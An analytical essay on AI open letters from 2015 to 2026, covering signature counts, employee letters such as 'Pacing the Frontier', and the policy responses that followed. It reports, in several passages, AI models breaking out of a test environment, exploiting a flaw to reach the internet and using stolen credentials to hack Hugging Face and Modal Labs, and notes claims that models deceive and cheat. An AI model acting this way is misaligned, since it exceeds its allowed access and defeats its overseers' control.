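The *Statement on Superintelligence* is the only one with no obvious outside event behind it. By 2026, though, AI was in the news so often that a letter published on any day would have followed some event, so the longer gaps between letters are better evidence of what prompts them. Of twenty of the best-known AI letters since 2015, none appeared between the weapons pledge in 2018 and the pause letter in March 2023, and eight came out in 2026. If campaigners had been using letters to keep a neglected subject in public conversation, they would have needed them most in the years before ChatGPT.

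The second series was also too irregular to hold attention by itself. Suppose a letter produces 40 news stories in its first week and half as many in each week after that. A new letter every four weeks would keep the average at about 20 stories a week. But the gaps between the five texts were roughly 4, 19, 28 and 4 weeks, and coverage of a letter would have ended long before the 19th week. Even if coverage took four weeks to halve, a letter would produce only one or two stories a week after 19 weeks, and about one every three weeks after 28. Something else must have kept AI risk in the news for most of that time, and letters by other groups filled only part of the longest gap.

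No one seems to have published a count of news stories for each of these letters, so how quickly coverage faded is unknown. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys are too far apart to help much. Two of them were twenty months apart, and the Red Lines call and the *Statement on Superintelligence* both came near the end of that gap, so the surveys can't show whether the rise in awareness came before or after the letters.

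There is better evidence about what governments were responding to in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, and used stolen credentials to breach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). The 21 countries cited escapes like this one in their September statement, and also mentioned warnings from scientists and executives. The Center for AI Safety organises open letters itself, but when its newsletter *AISN #78* covered the escapes and two open letters in the same issue, the headline was about the escapes.

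Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), published four months before the Hugging Face breach, argues that rapid progress on global rules might need a crisis. If so, the timing of a letter matters less than whether people remember its proposals when a crisis comes.

### Does each letter get less notice than the last?

Signature totals have not declined steadily. Compared with the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's February 2024 letter about long-term threats, including AI, drew less than a tenth as many names, but the *Statement on Superintelligence* drew more than four times as many. The statement also kept gaining names, from about 700 at launch to more than 50,000 soon afterwards and later 134,015, while the pause letter gained hardly any after its first six months.

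Signature counts are a rough measure of public attention, because supporters can find a letter through a mailing list or an advertisement without seeing a news story. The institute started a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, which may have brought in some of the later names. The totals also can't be compared across the whole series, because the Red Lines call is open only to people "of significant standing or achievement" and could expect a few hundred names at most.

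The number of signatories fell between two texts by some of the same organisers. On September 24, 2026, two of the groups behind the Red Lines call and AI Safety Connect published a follow-up during the UN General Assembly. Four days later, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) listed 22 organisations and nine individuals, whereas the Red Lines call had begun with over 70 organisations and more than 200 individuals. The follow-up may have had far less preparation, and the 21 governments had published their own statement two days before it. But the drop is large, and it came when AI escapes were making the subject more urgent.

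Readers also learn less from the famous names with each letter. When Hinton signed the extinction statement in May 2023, he had just left Google, and readers learned that one of the founders of the field was seriously worried. By October 2026 everyone who followed the subject knew that. His name and Yoshua Bengio's were still in the headline of Nichols' article, which also mentioned that both had signed many earlier letters. Readers learned more from Lie's signature, because he represented a group of experts who had not been prominent in those letters.

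Reporters have started to treat each letter as part of a series. Jackson compared the Red Lines call with both letters of 2023, and the report in The Jakarta Post connected the *Statement on Superintelligence* to the Red Lines call. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop noted that the leading companies had ignored the request for a pause. Such coverage gives old letters a little more publicity, but it also reminds readers, with each new letter, that nobody met the earlier demands.

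### Four letters in sixteen days

In July 2026, letter organisers were competing for attention with one another as well as with other news. *We Must Act Now*, the Nobel laureates' appeal from Rome, the Microsoft-led *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* and *Pacing the Frontier* all came out within sixteen days. Anthropic also published its own position on open-weight models.

A reader who saw all four headlines could have concluded that AI experts wanted the government to prepare for mass unemployment, keep AI away from nuclear weapons, leave powerful models open to everyone, and build the means to slow them down. These demands are mostly compatible, but a reader would need more than the headlines to see that. The signatories also overlapped. OpenAI later signed the letter on open weights, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

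Willison covered the last two letters and Anthropic's reply in a single blog post, which he introduced as a summary of "the past few weeks of open letters". This is an example of crowding, in which a commentator who might have written a post about one letter writes a few paragraphs about each. Open letters had also become familiar enough for someone to publish a satirical *Open Letter on Open Letters*. The joke works only on people who have seen many open letters, so it is a sign of fatigue among specialists but not necessarily among the public.

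*Pacing the Frontier* still collected more than 1,300 signatures and a congressman's support within about a week, despite competing with other letters. Disagreement between letters can also help, because reporters may find an argument between two groups of experts more interesting than another warning. The letters of July 2026 had to share public attention, but without counts of coverage, nobody can tell whether any of them would have done much better alone.

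### How organisers stay in the news

The most visible tactic is finding new kinds of signatories. Reporters had little reason to be surprised by a third list of AI researchers, but a list with both Bannon and Rice on it was news. A broader coalition agrees on less, however. The scientists who signed the October 2026 letter could ask for containment standards and an incident registry because they worked in related fields, while unions, churches and parents' groups had to settle for principles.

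The Future of Life Institute also released a poll with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which gave reporters a second piece of news. It found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark turned the second figure into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone can want a few more rules than now and still want American companies to build it first. The relevant figure is the 64%, which is already a clear majority.

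A deadline can produce news twice, once when organisers announce it and again when it passes. The institute did this in September 2023, at the end of the six-month pause it had called for. The organisers of the Red Lines call have a harder task, because the passing of their deadline on December 31, 2026 will mainly show that governments did not do what 300 prominent people asked. Their follow-up mentioned the deadline once, as something they had asked for a year earlier, and did not repeat the request. It asked governments to open negotiations immediately and to limit AI systems that improve themselves until they can do so safely.

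They published both texts during the General Assembly, when leaders are in one place and reporters are already covering them. Summits also bring an audience, but governments make their own announcements there. When OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026, the French Center for AI Safety, one of the Red Lines organisers, criticised it as too weak. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. By criticising the call, the center got into the news without a new letter and could make a specific complaint about one document.

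### Repeating a demand until someone needs it

A series of letters can also keep a proposal in circulation. In September 2024 a group of scientists called for an international body to make sure states adopt basic safety measures, "including model registration, disclosure, and tripwires", according to Fortune (2024). A tripwire here is a capability level that triggers a response. The scientists saw the body as a long-term goal, and few people outside the field noticed.

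Two years later, leaders of 21 countries suggested a body with very similar functions. By the end of that September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested a "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and releases and collect reports of incidents. The letter from 400 scientists came two weeks after that, so it supported an idea that some governments were already considering.

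The 2024 letter was not solely responsible either, because Guterres had said in 2023 that he would welcome an AI agency modelled on the one for atomic energy. But when officials were looking for a response to the escapes of summer 2026, scientists had already described the institution several times, in enough detail for a government statement. The availability of that description did not depend on continuous public attention.

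## What changes when employees of AI companies sign?

Most of the scientists who asked for an international body in 2024 and 2026 worked outside the companies they wanted it to oversee. When a company's own employees sign a letter, readers can learn more from their names, and the signers have more ways to get what they want.

Employees may have seen things the company hasn't published, such as an unreleased model's test results or a safety check that managers skipped. Confidentiality agreements usually stop them from describing these things, so readers learn that people with access to the evidence are worried, but not exactly why.

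Employees also risk more than professors do by signing. Their employer can fire them, and some start-ups can threaten to take away shares worth more than their salary. Someone who signs anyway probably means it, like the physicists who gave up funding from the "Star Wars" missile-defense program. But employees have much less to fear if their chief executive has signed the same text.

Finally, employees can stop working. Engineers who want their company to cancel a contract can refuse to write the code for it, whereas a professor has to persuade the company's managers. Refusing works best when the engineers are hard to replace and their own employer can meet their demand.

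### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage. In April 2018 news outlets published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from more than 3,000 employees. They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

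In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Pichai then gave the employees part of the policy they wanted by publishing principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work.

Employee protest very likely caused Google's decision not to renew its Project Maven contract, since the company had been defending the contract and hoping for more military work. But the Department of Defense continued the project with other contractors, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in 2025.

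### OpenAI and Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Three days later, employees threatened in an open letter to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and all its members resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped remove Altman.

By the night of November 21, Altman had a deal to return. The employees did not get everything they had asked for, because Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had fired him, kept a seat on the new board.

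The employees' threat to leave was credible because they had other jobs to go to, and ignoring it would have left the board with almost no staff. Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the letter was not the only cause of it. Employees also had a financial reason to sign, apart from any loyalty to Altman. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without him.

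### The right to warn

The 13 people who published *A Right to Warn* in June 2024 had no such leverage. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees, according to the New York Post (2024), and those who had left had no work to withhold. The group could offer information, but complained that confidentiality agreements blocked them from sharing it with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", as quoted in The Hill.

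The signatories asked AI companies to let staff criticise them over risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. The letter did not cause OpenAI to stop enforcing agreements that barred former employees from criticising it, because the company had already promised to do so in May, after journalists reported that people who refused to sign them could lose their shares.

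California met some of the letter's demands in September 2025 with a law known as SB 53. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. This is narrower than what the letter asked for, since an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. The law's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had included whistleblower protections in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The letter may have strengthened the case for these protections, but Wiener was already working on AI safety legislation when it came out.

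### Google and OpenAI staff on military use

*We Will Not Be Divided*, the early 2026 letter from Google and OpenAI employees, responded to pressure on Anthropic from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The signatories asked their own leaders to stand with Anthropic and refuse to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight.

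Within days OpenAI had made its own agreement with the department, and the government was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out both uses, but critics doubted the wording was strong enough. Even if OpenAI was right, the letter had failed in its main purpose, which was to get the companies to hold out together. The signatories had told their leaders what they hoped for but had not threatened to resign over it.

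### What *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, differs from the other four letters because its signatories wanted something from the US government, and many of their bosses agreed with them.

*Pacing the Frontier* starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems do most of the work of building better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement, their capabilities might grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories wanted a US-supported international effort to build technical and governmental tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

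They did not say what the tools would be. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a detailed defence of the text, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected some suggestions. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, wanted first to make companies disclose more about how they train models and use them internally, and then to build ways for countries to verify one another's promises. Mowshowitz also linked to research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which concluded that outsiders can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if its developer reports enough detail. In principle, an inspector could then rerun a sample of the work done on a company's chips to check that it matched what the company had declared.

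A practical reason to involve the government is that rivals that privately agree to hold back their products can break competition law, a problem Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised when he signed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the companies want someone neutral to check that a slowdown is real and hold them all to the same rules.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. The signatories also did not name an agency, sum of money, deadline or bill, or say how anyone would decide when to slow down.

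The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes two critics of the statement. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. This is a serious problem for any slowdown, and it is why the signatories asked for an international effort. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". This is a stronger objection to a chief executive than to an engineer, and the list included both.

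### The executives and the two endorsements

Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did several of the company's co-founders, including Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. Google's signatories included Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who leads work on AI safety. Meta's included its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Sutskever, who has since left OpenAI, signed too, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was conspicuously missing.

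Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic said its own research, published the month before, pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more tentative, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work.

Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI, too, had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's endorsement was therefore not a concession that its employees had won from reluctant managers.

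An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the company's chief executive, so signing required little courage, and some employees may have felt pressure to add their names. Signing was riskier at Meta. On the day the letter came out, Mark Zuckerberg criticised rival labs for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tight control of AI would mean abandoning American values. Zhao and the other signatories from Meta publicly departed from his position, so their signatures are better evidence of what they believe than those of Anthropic employees.

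The signatories also disagreed with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". An OpenAI colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping. Before joining OpenAI, Dean Ball had objected that the *Statement on Superintelligence* didn't explain how a moratorium would work. He signed this letter, which asks for a mechanism, because he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary but was sure there should be a plan for one.

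### How many employees signed?

The list had 1,134 names at launch, 1,171 on July 29 and, by Willison's count, 1,324 by August 2. So about 86% of the people on it by then had signed before it was public. If many of their colleagues had been holding back for fear of standing alone, seeing more than a thousand names should have led many of them to sign, but only 190 more people did. The organisers may already have reached most of the people who were willing to sign.

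Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of July 28, and Mowshowitz reproduced his figures.

| Company | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Trask acknowledged that these figures were rough. He counted signatures by searching the letter's website for each company's name, which could count someone twice if the page repeated their employer beneath a comment. The staff numbers are weaker because they come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves. They include some people who have left and miss employees who don't have a profile. The figure of 10,219 staff for Google must cover only Google DeepMind, since Google employs far more people,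 but the signatures may include people from the rest of the company.

The denominators also include non-technical staff such as recruiters and lawyers. If half of Anthropic's staff did technical work and all 546 signatories came from that half, nearly 20% of its technical staff would have signed. Mowshowitz pointed out that the share who signed was also much higher among the most senior people.

The ranking is probably still right. For the true share of OpenAI's staff who signed to match Anthropic's, LinkedIn's count of OpenAI's staff would have to be almost three times the real number, and its count of Anthropic's would have to be accurate. But the shares don't measure support, because someone who didn't sign may not have heard of the letter before it came out, or may have wanted a stronger one.

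More than 90% of OpenAI's employees signed the 2023 letter about Altman, enough to shut the company down if they had all left. OpenAI could have replaced the 3.3% who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, although losing Pachocki and Chen would have hurt the company. These signatories did not threaten to leave, and the US government does not depend on their work as OpenAI's board did. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post similarly argued that employees' letters are effective when they put pressure on management and that this one was unlikely to change US policy.

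### Was the wording too soft?

Mowshowitz called *Pacing the Frontier* the most important open letter in years and thought it had gone about as far as it could without losing important signatories. He liked the word "pace" because it was new enough to avoid the arguments about a "pause". He also liked that people could sign if they thought a slowdown might one day be necessary, even if they opposed one now.

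Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, went through the letter clause by clause and found it too gentle. The letter begins by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares thought this was an odd way to describe a disagreement among experts over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is closer to 2% or 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening sentence was the softest in the letter.

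Soares approved of the warning about automated research and of the admission that society might need to buy time. He objected to the proposed uses of that time, which were addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight.

He thought the phrase "emerging risks" was misleadingly ambiguous. The public would think of problems AI companies already have, such as models that break out of test environments, but he suspected that many of the signatories meant future machines that could replace humanity. He also thought that security measures would be useless against AI that was rapidly improving itself, and that mentioning them made the problem sound manageable by ordinary methods. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

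Mowshowitz preferred that version too, but thought that many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. He accepted that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it. He argued that security and oversight are necessary even if they aren't sufficient, and that officials who agree to them can learn later that they need to do more.

Soares and Mowshowitz also disagreed about the phrase that introduces the request, which refers to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares thought the companies were pretending to have the situation under control. Mowshowitz read the phrase as a pitch to the White House, which would find it easier to extend an existing policy than to adopt a new one.

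Both welcomed the letter, and Soares thanked its organisers. They disagreed about whether officials who accept a mild version of a problem go on to accept the serious one. Two months later, the White House and six AI companies agreed on security measures and oversight, but the agreement didn't address the pace of development, which is roughly what Soares had feared. Still, nothing suggests that a letter with the word "stop" in it would have led the same White House to do more, and it would probably have lost OpenAI's support.

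### Why many headlines said "slow down"

The staff asked for tools that would make it possible to slow AI development if necessary, but some news coverage said that they wanted a slowdown. ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN news service report, began by saying that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety could catch up, then quoted the actual request in the next paragraph. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) made the same mistake in its headline. Notebookcheck's headline also said that the staff wanted Washington to slow AI down, but its article described the request correctly.

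Part of the explanation is that the request has two steps. The signatories wanted help to build something that someone might later use to slow AI down, and a headline writer with ten words will be tempted to mention only the slowdown. The word "pace" adds to the confusion, because few readers would know what it means to pace a technology. It could mean setting any speed, but the context suggests slowing down, since the letter talks about buying time and going faster wouldn't require an international effort.

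Some signatories also encouraged this reading. Gao's call to slow down the race was more quotable than anything in the shared text. On the day of the launch, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and Anthropic mentioned "the ability to slow it" in a comment to CNN. A reporter could reasonably conclude that many of these people wanted a slowdown, and some did, but they had not asked the government for one.

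On the day the letter came out, SiliconANGLE got this right in its headline, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

### What followed, August to December 2026

Josh Gottheimer and Ted Lieu, both members of Congress, took up the letter. Lieu connected it to a proposed bill on an AI "kill switch", The Next Web reported.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, dated September 3, five state lawmakers behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to immediately negotiate a shared framework for pacing AI, with independent checks (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). One of the five was Wiener, the sponsor of California's whistleblower rules. The lawmakers turned to the companies because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, whereas the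 employees had asked for the government's help because the companies could not coordinate by themselves.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, not just prepare to do so. He proposed three steps. First, every company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

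He also explained why he now wanted something he thought had made little sense in 2023. He argued that the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, so trying to solve the problem was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, he said, so researchers could make good use of an extra year or two.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and that Demis Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

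President Trump responded on September 29 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of control: companies monitor their own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole process. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

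The White House took steps that September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in November, and Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but he gave no details. A hotline lets two governments tell each other about an accident, but it doesn't give either of them a way to slow AI development or check that the other has done so.

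Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, outlined a federal law for frontier companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside the companies, and would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block dangerous training runs or releases. The waiting period is probably the closest thing to a concrete pacing tool that anyone had proposed to Congress by then, and Amodei was among those who had signed the request for such tools.

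VandeHei and Allen report that other leaders spoke up the same day. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI.

Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, while businesses that build many small custom models can't. Whether those businesses would face that cost depends on how Congress defined frontier companies. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

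By December, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. It is harder to tell whether the government has funded the letter's request, because the signatories never said which agency should do the work or what it would cost. Neither the accord nor the hotline is a programme to build tools for pacing AI.

### The letter or the hack?

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, a week before the letter came out. Its agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Some of what followed the letter would have happened anyway because of this disclosure.

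The hack probably did not prompt the letter. The text never mentions it, and a week is very little time for rival companies to agree on wording and for organisers to collect 1,134 names. The argument also predates the hack. In June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios, and had warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. That month, Anthropic's chief executive complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved too slowly for AI. But the hack must have made the letter more persuasive. Mowshowitz wrote that before the hack he would have called a slowdown premature, and viemccoy gave "recent events" as a reason for putting more resources into making AI behave as intended.

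The responses in September look more like reactions to the hack than to the employees' letter. The state lawmakers opened with reports of AI agents hacking companies and never named the letter. Amodei said he changed his mind because of how fast AI was improving itself and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He linked to the letter only as the source of a phrase. The White House accord includes a request that companies keep their models from hacking other systems. Mascellino connects that language to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Basu describes the whole accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. The hotline with China is for reporting incidents.

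The most visible sign of the letter's influence is vocabulary. The lawmakers wrote about initiatives "to pace the frontier of AI development", and Amodei put the phrase in the titles of both essays. Even this isn't conclusive, because Anthropic had already written in June about the lack of tools to pace AI deliberately.

The letter seems to have mattered less than OpenAI's disclosure of the hack. Without the letter, there would probably still have been an accord and a hotline, and Amodei would probably still have called for a slowdown, perhaps under another title. Without the hack, it is hard to see why a White House opposed to new AI rules would have acted on the letter. The letter did give Gottheimer and Lieu something to support, and it showed that senior people at rival companies would sign the same request, which outsiders could not have known for certain before.

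### Slowing down from the inside

Some companies slowed down for a while without waiting for the government. Altman said that the hack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. This partly supports Sinofsky, since a company can evidently stop for a few weeks without a treaty, but it doesn't show that one could stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

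Employees may have contributed to these delays. VandeHei and Allen cite an Axios report from late November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Managers who depend on those people have a reason to listen, whether or not anyone writes a letter. But the hack and the other incidents also gave managers their own reasons to be careful, and neither company has said how much its staff influenced the decision.

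## Do these warnings serve the AI companies?

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis have all signed warnings about the kind of product their companies sell, and critics suspect a commercial motive. Some call the warnings advertising, because saying that a product might end civilisation implies that it is very powerful. Some think the companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Others worry less about motives and say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. A warning could have any one of these effects without the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

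### Is a warning good advertising?

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives talk up a future danger, which makes current problems look small and suggests that only the people who built the systems can control them. Most companies play down the dangers of their products, and even the nuclear industry never tried talking them up. Kayser-Bril contrasts the AI companies with cigarette makers, whose executives met in New York in December 1953, after scientists had found evidence that smoking was dangerous, and responded by asking for more research, a tactic that many industries later copied.

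Such warnings could help AI companies, though, in a way they wouldn't help nuclear power companies. The risk of a meltdown doesn't make a reactor generate more electricity. But a model that can break into a bank's computers can probably also find the flaws the bank needs to fix, so the danger and the usefulness come from the same abilities. An investor who hears a chief executive worry about superintelligence may conclude that the company is close to building it.

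The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a version of this argument about the pause letter in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism of a technology that exaggerates its power. The letter had cited OpenAI's own paper for the claim that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, but they thought exams designed for people were a poor measure of a model's usefulness. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender were harsher in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which describes such warnings as "glorified press releases". They complained that campaigners relied on company research that nobody outside could check. Dave Karpf similarly suspects that AI companies need a steady supply of such talk.

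The letter probably did make GPT-4 seem more impressive than it was. But it mainly warned about more powerful systems, and since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, losing control of AI seems less far-fetched than it did in 2023.

It is unclear whether warnings bring in money. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite an estimate that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while warnings were spreading. They think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both, because it would have attracted investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. Nobody seems to have checked whether a particular letter changed a company's share price or the terms of its next funding round.

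The harm to the companies is easier to see. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October 2026, lawmakers and White House officials regarded AI leaders as "a monumental political liability". This doesn't prove that the executives were sincere, since advertising can backfire, but a company that only wanted to impress customers could have boasted about its models without mentioning extinction.

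### Elon Musk's new company

Musk is the clearest case of a signatory with a conflict of interest. Khaleej Times reported that a business filing lists him as director of X.AI, a company founded on March 9, 2023. The pause letter he signed is dated March 22, 13 days later. By April, Musk was discussing funding with investors and had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for the project, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2023).

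He also had a financial connection to the organisers. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter cited, said the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, as quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Spinellis pointed out in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 would mainly have stopped OpenAI while its competitors caught up. X.AI didn't have a model yet, so a six-month pause would hardly have set it back.

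Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, long before he founded X.AI. Someone who sincerely feared AI might also start a company after deciding that nobody else would stop. His behaviour fits that explanation about as well as it fits the cynical one. A public promise to keep X.AI below the GPT-4 threshold until the labs agreed on safety rules would have been much better evidence of good faith than a signature.

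Fortune reported in July 2023 that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had become an adviser to Musk's company xAI, less than two months after his organisation published the extinction statement. It is harder to see what xAI gained from the statement, since it made no demands and Musk did not sign it.

### Would regulation protect the largest companies?

David Sacks dismissed Amodei's proposals as regulatory capture, and his argument was about fixed costs. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on safety audits. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, but 50% for a start-up with $40 million. The large company might be better off with the law than without it.

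Secrecy can help the same companies. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI had cited preventing misuse as one reason for withholding details of GPT-4, and they expected the letter to lead to models being "locked down even more". In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that the greatest risks of a technology have usually come from the people who control it. If so, rules that leave fewer people in control of powerful AI could add to the danger.

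Legislators can deal with the start-up problem by exempting small developers, and many of the proposals in AI letters would apply only to the most powerful models. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a challenger would have to start paying just as it became a serious competitor. By then, though, the cost would be a much smaller share of its budget.

Companies can also want rules for the sake of predictability, since a business that plans years ahead may prefer a strict law to a president's changing decisions. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico reporting that AI executives who had supported Donald Trump's deregulation agenda later called his improvised crackdown worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed.

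One sign of capture would be a company lobbying for provisions that burden its rivals far more than itself, such as a licence with conditions that only it already meets. Another would be a company whose leaders endorse a rule in public while its lobbyists try to weaken it, so that voters see regulation but the company is hardly restrained. Internal documents would be stronger evidence. Historians know what the cigarette industry was planning because lawsuits forced companies to release theirs. Kayser-Bril has no such documents about AI. He suggests that the executives "perhaps" agreed on their strategy in secret but more likely just noticed that the story worked.

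### What the lobbying record shows

AI companies have been spending more on lobbying. Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million, both company records, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Golem reports that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly double.

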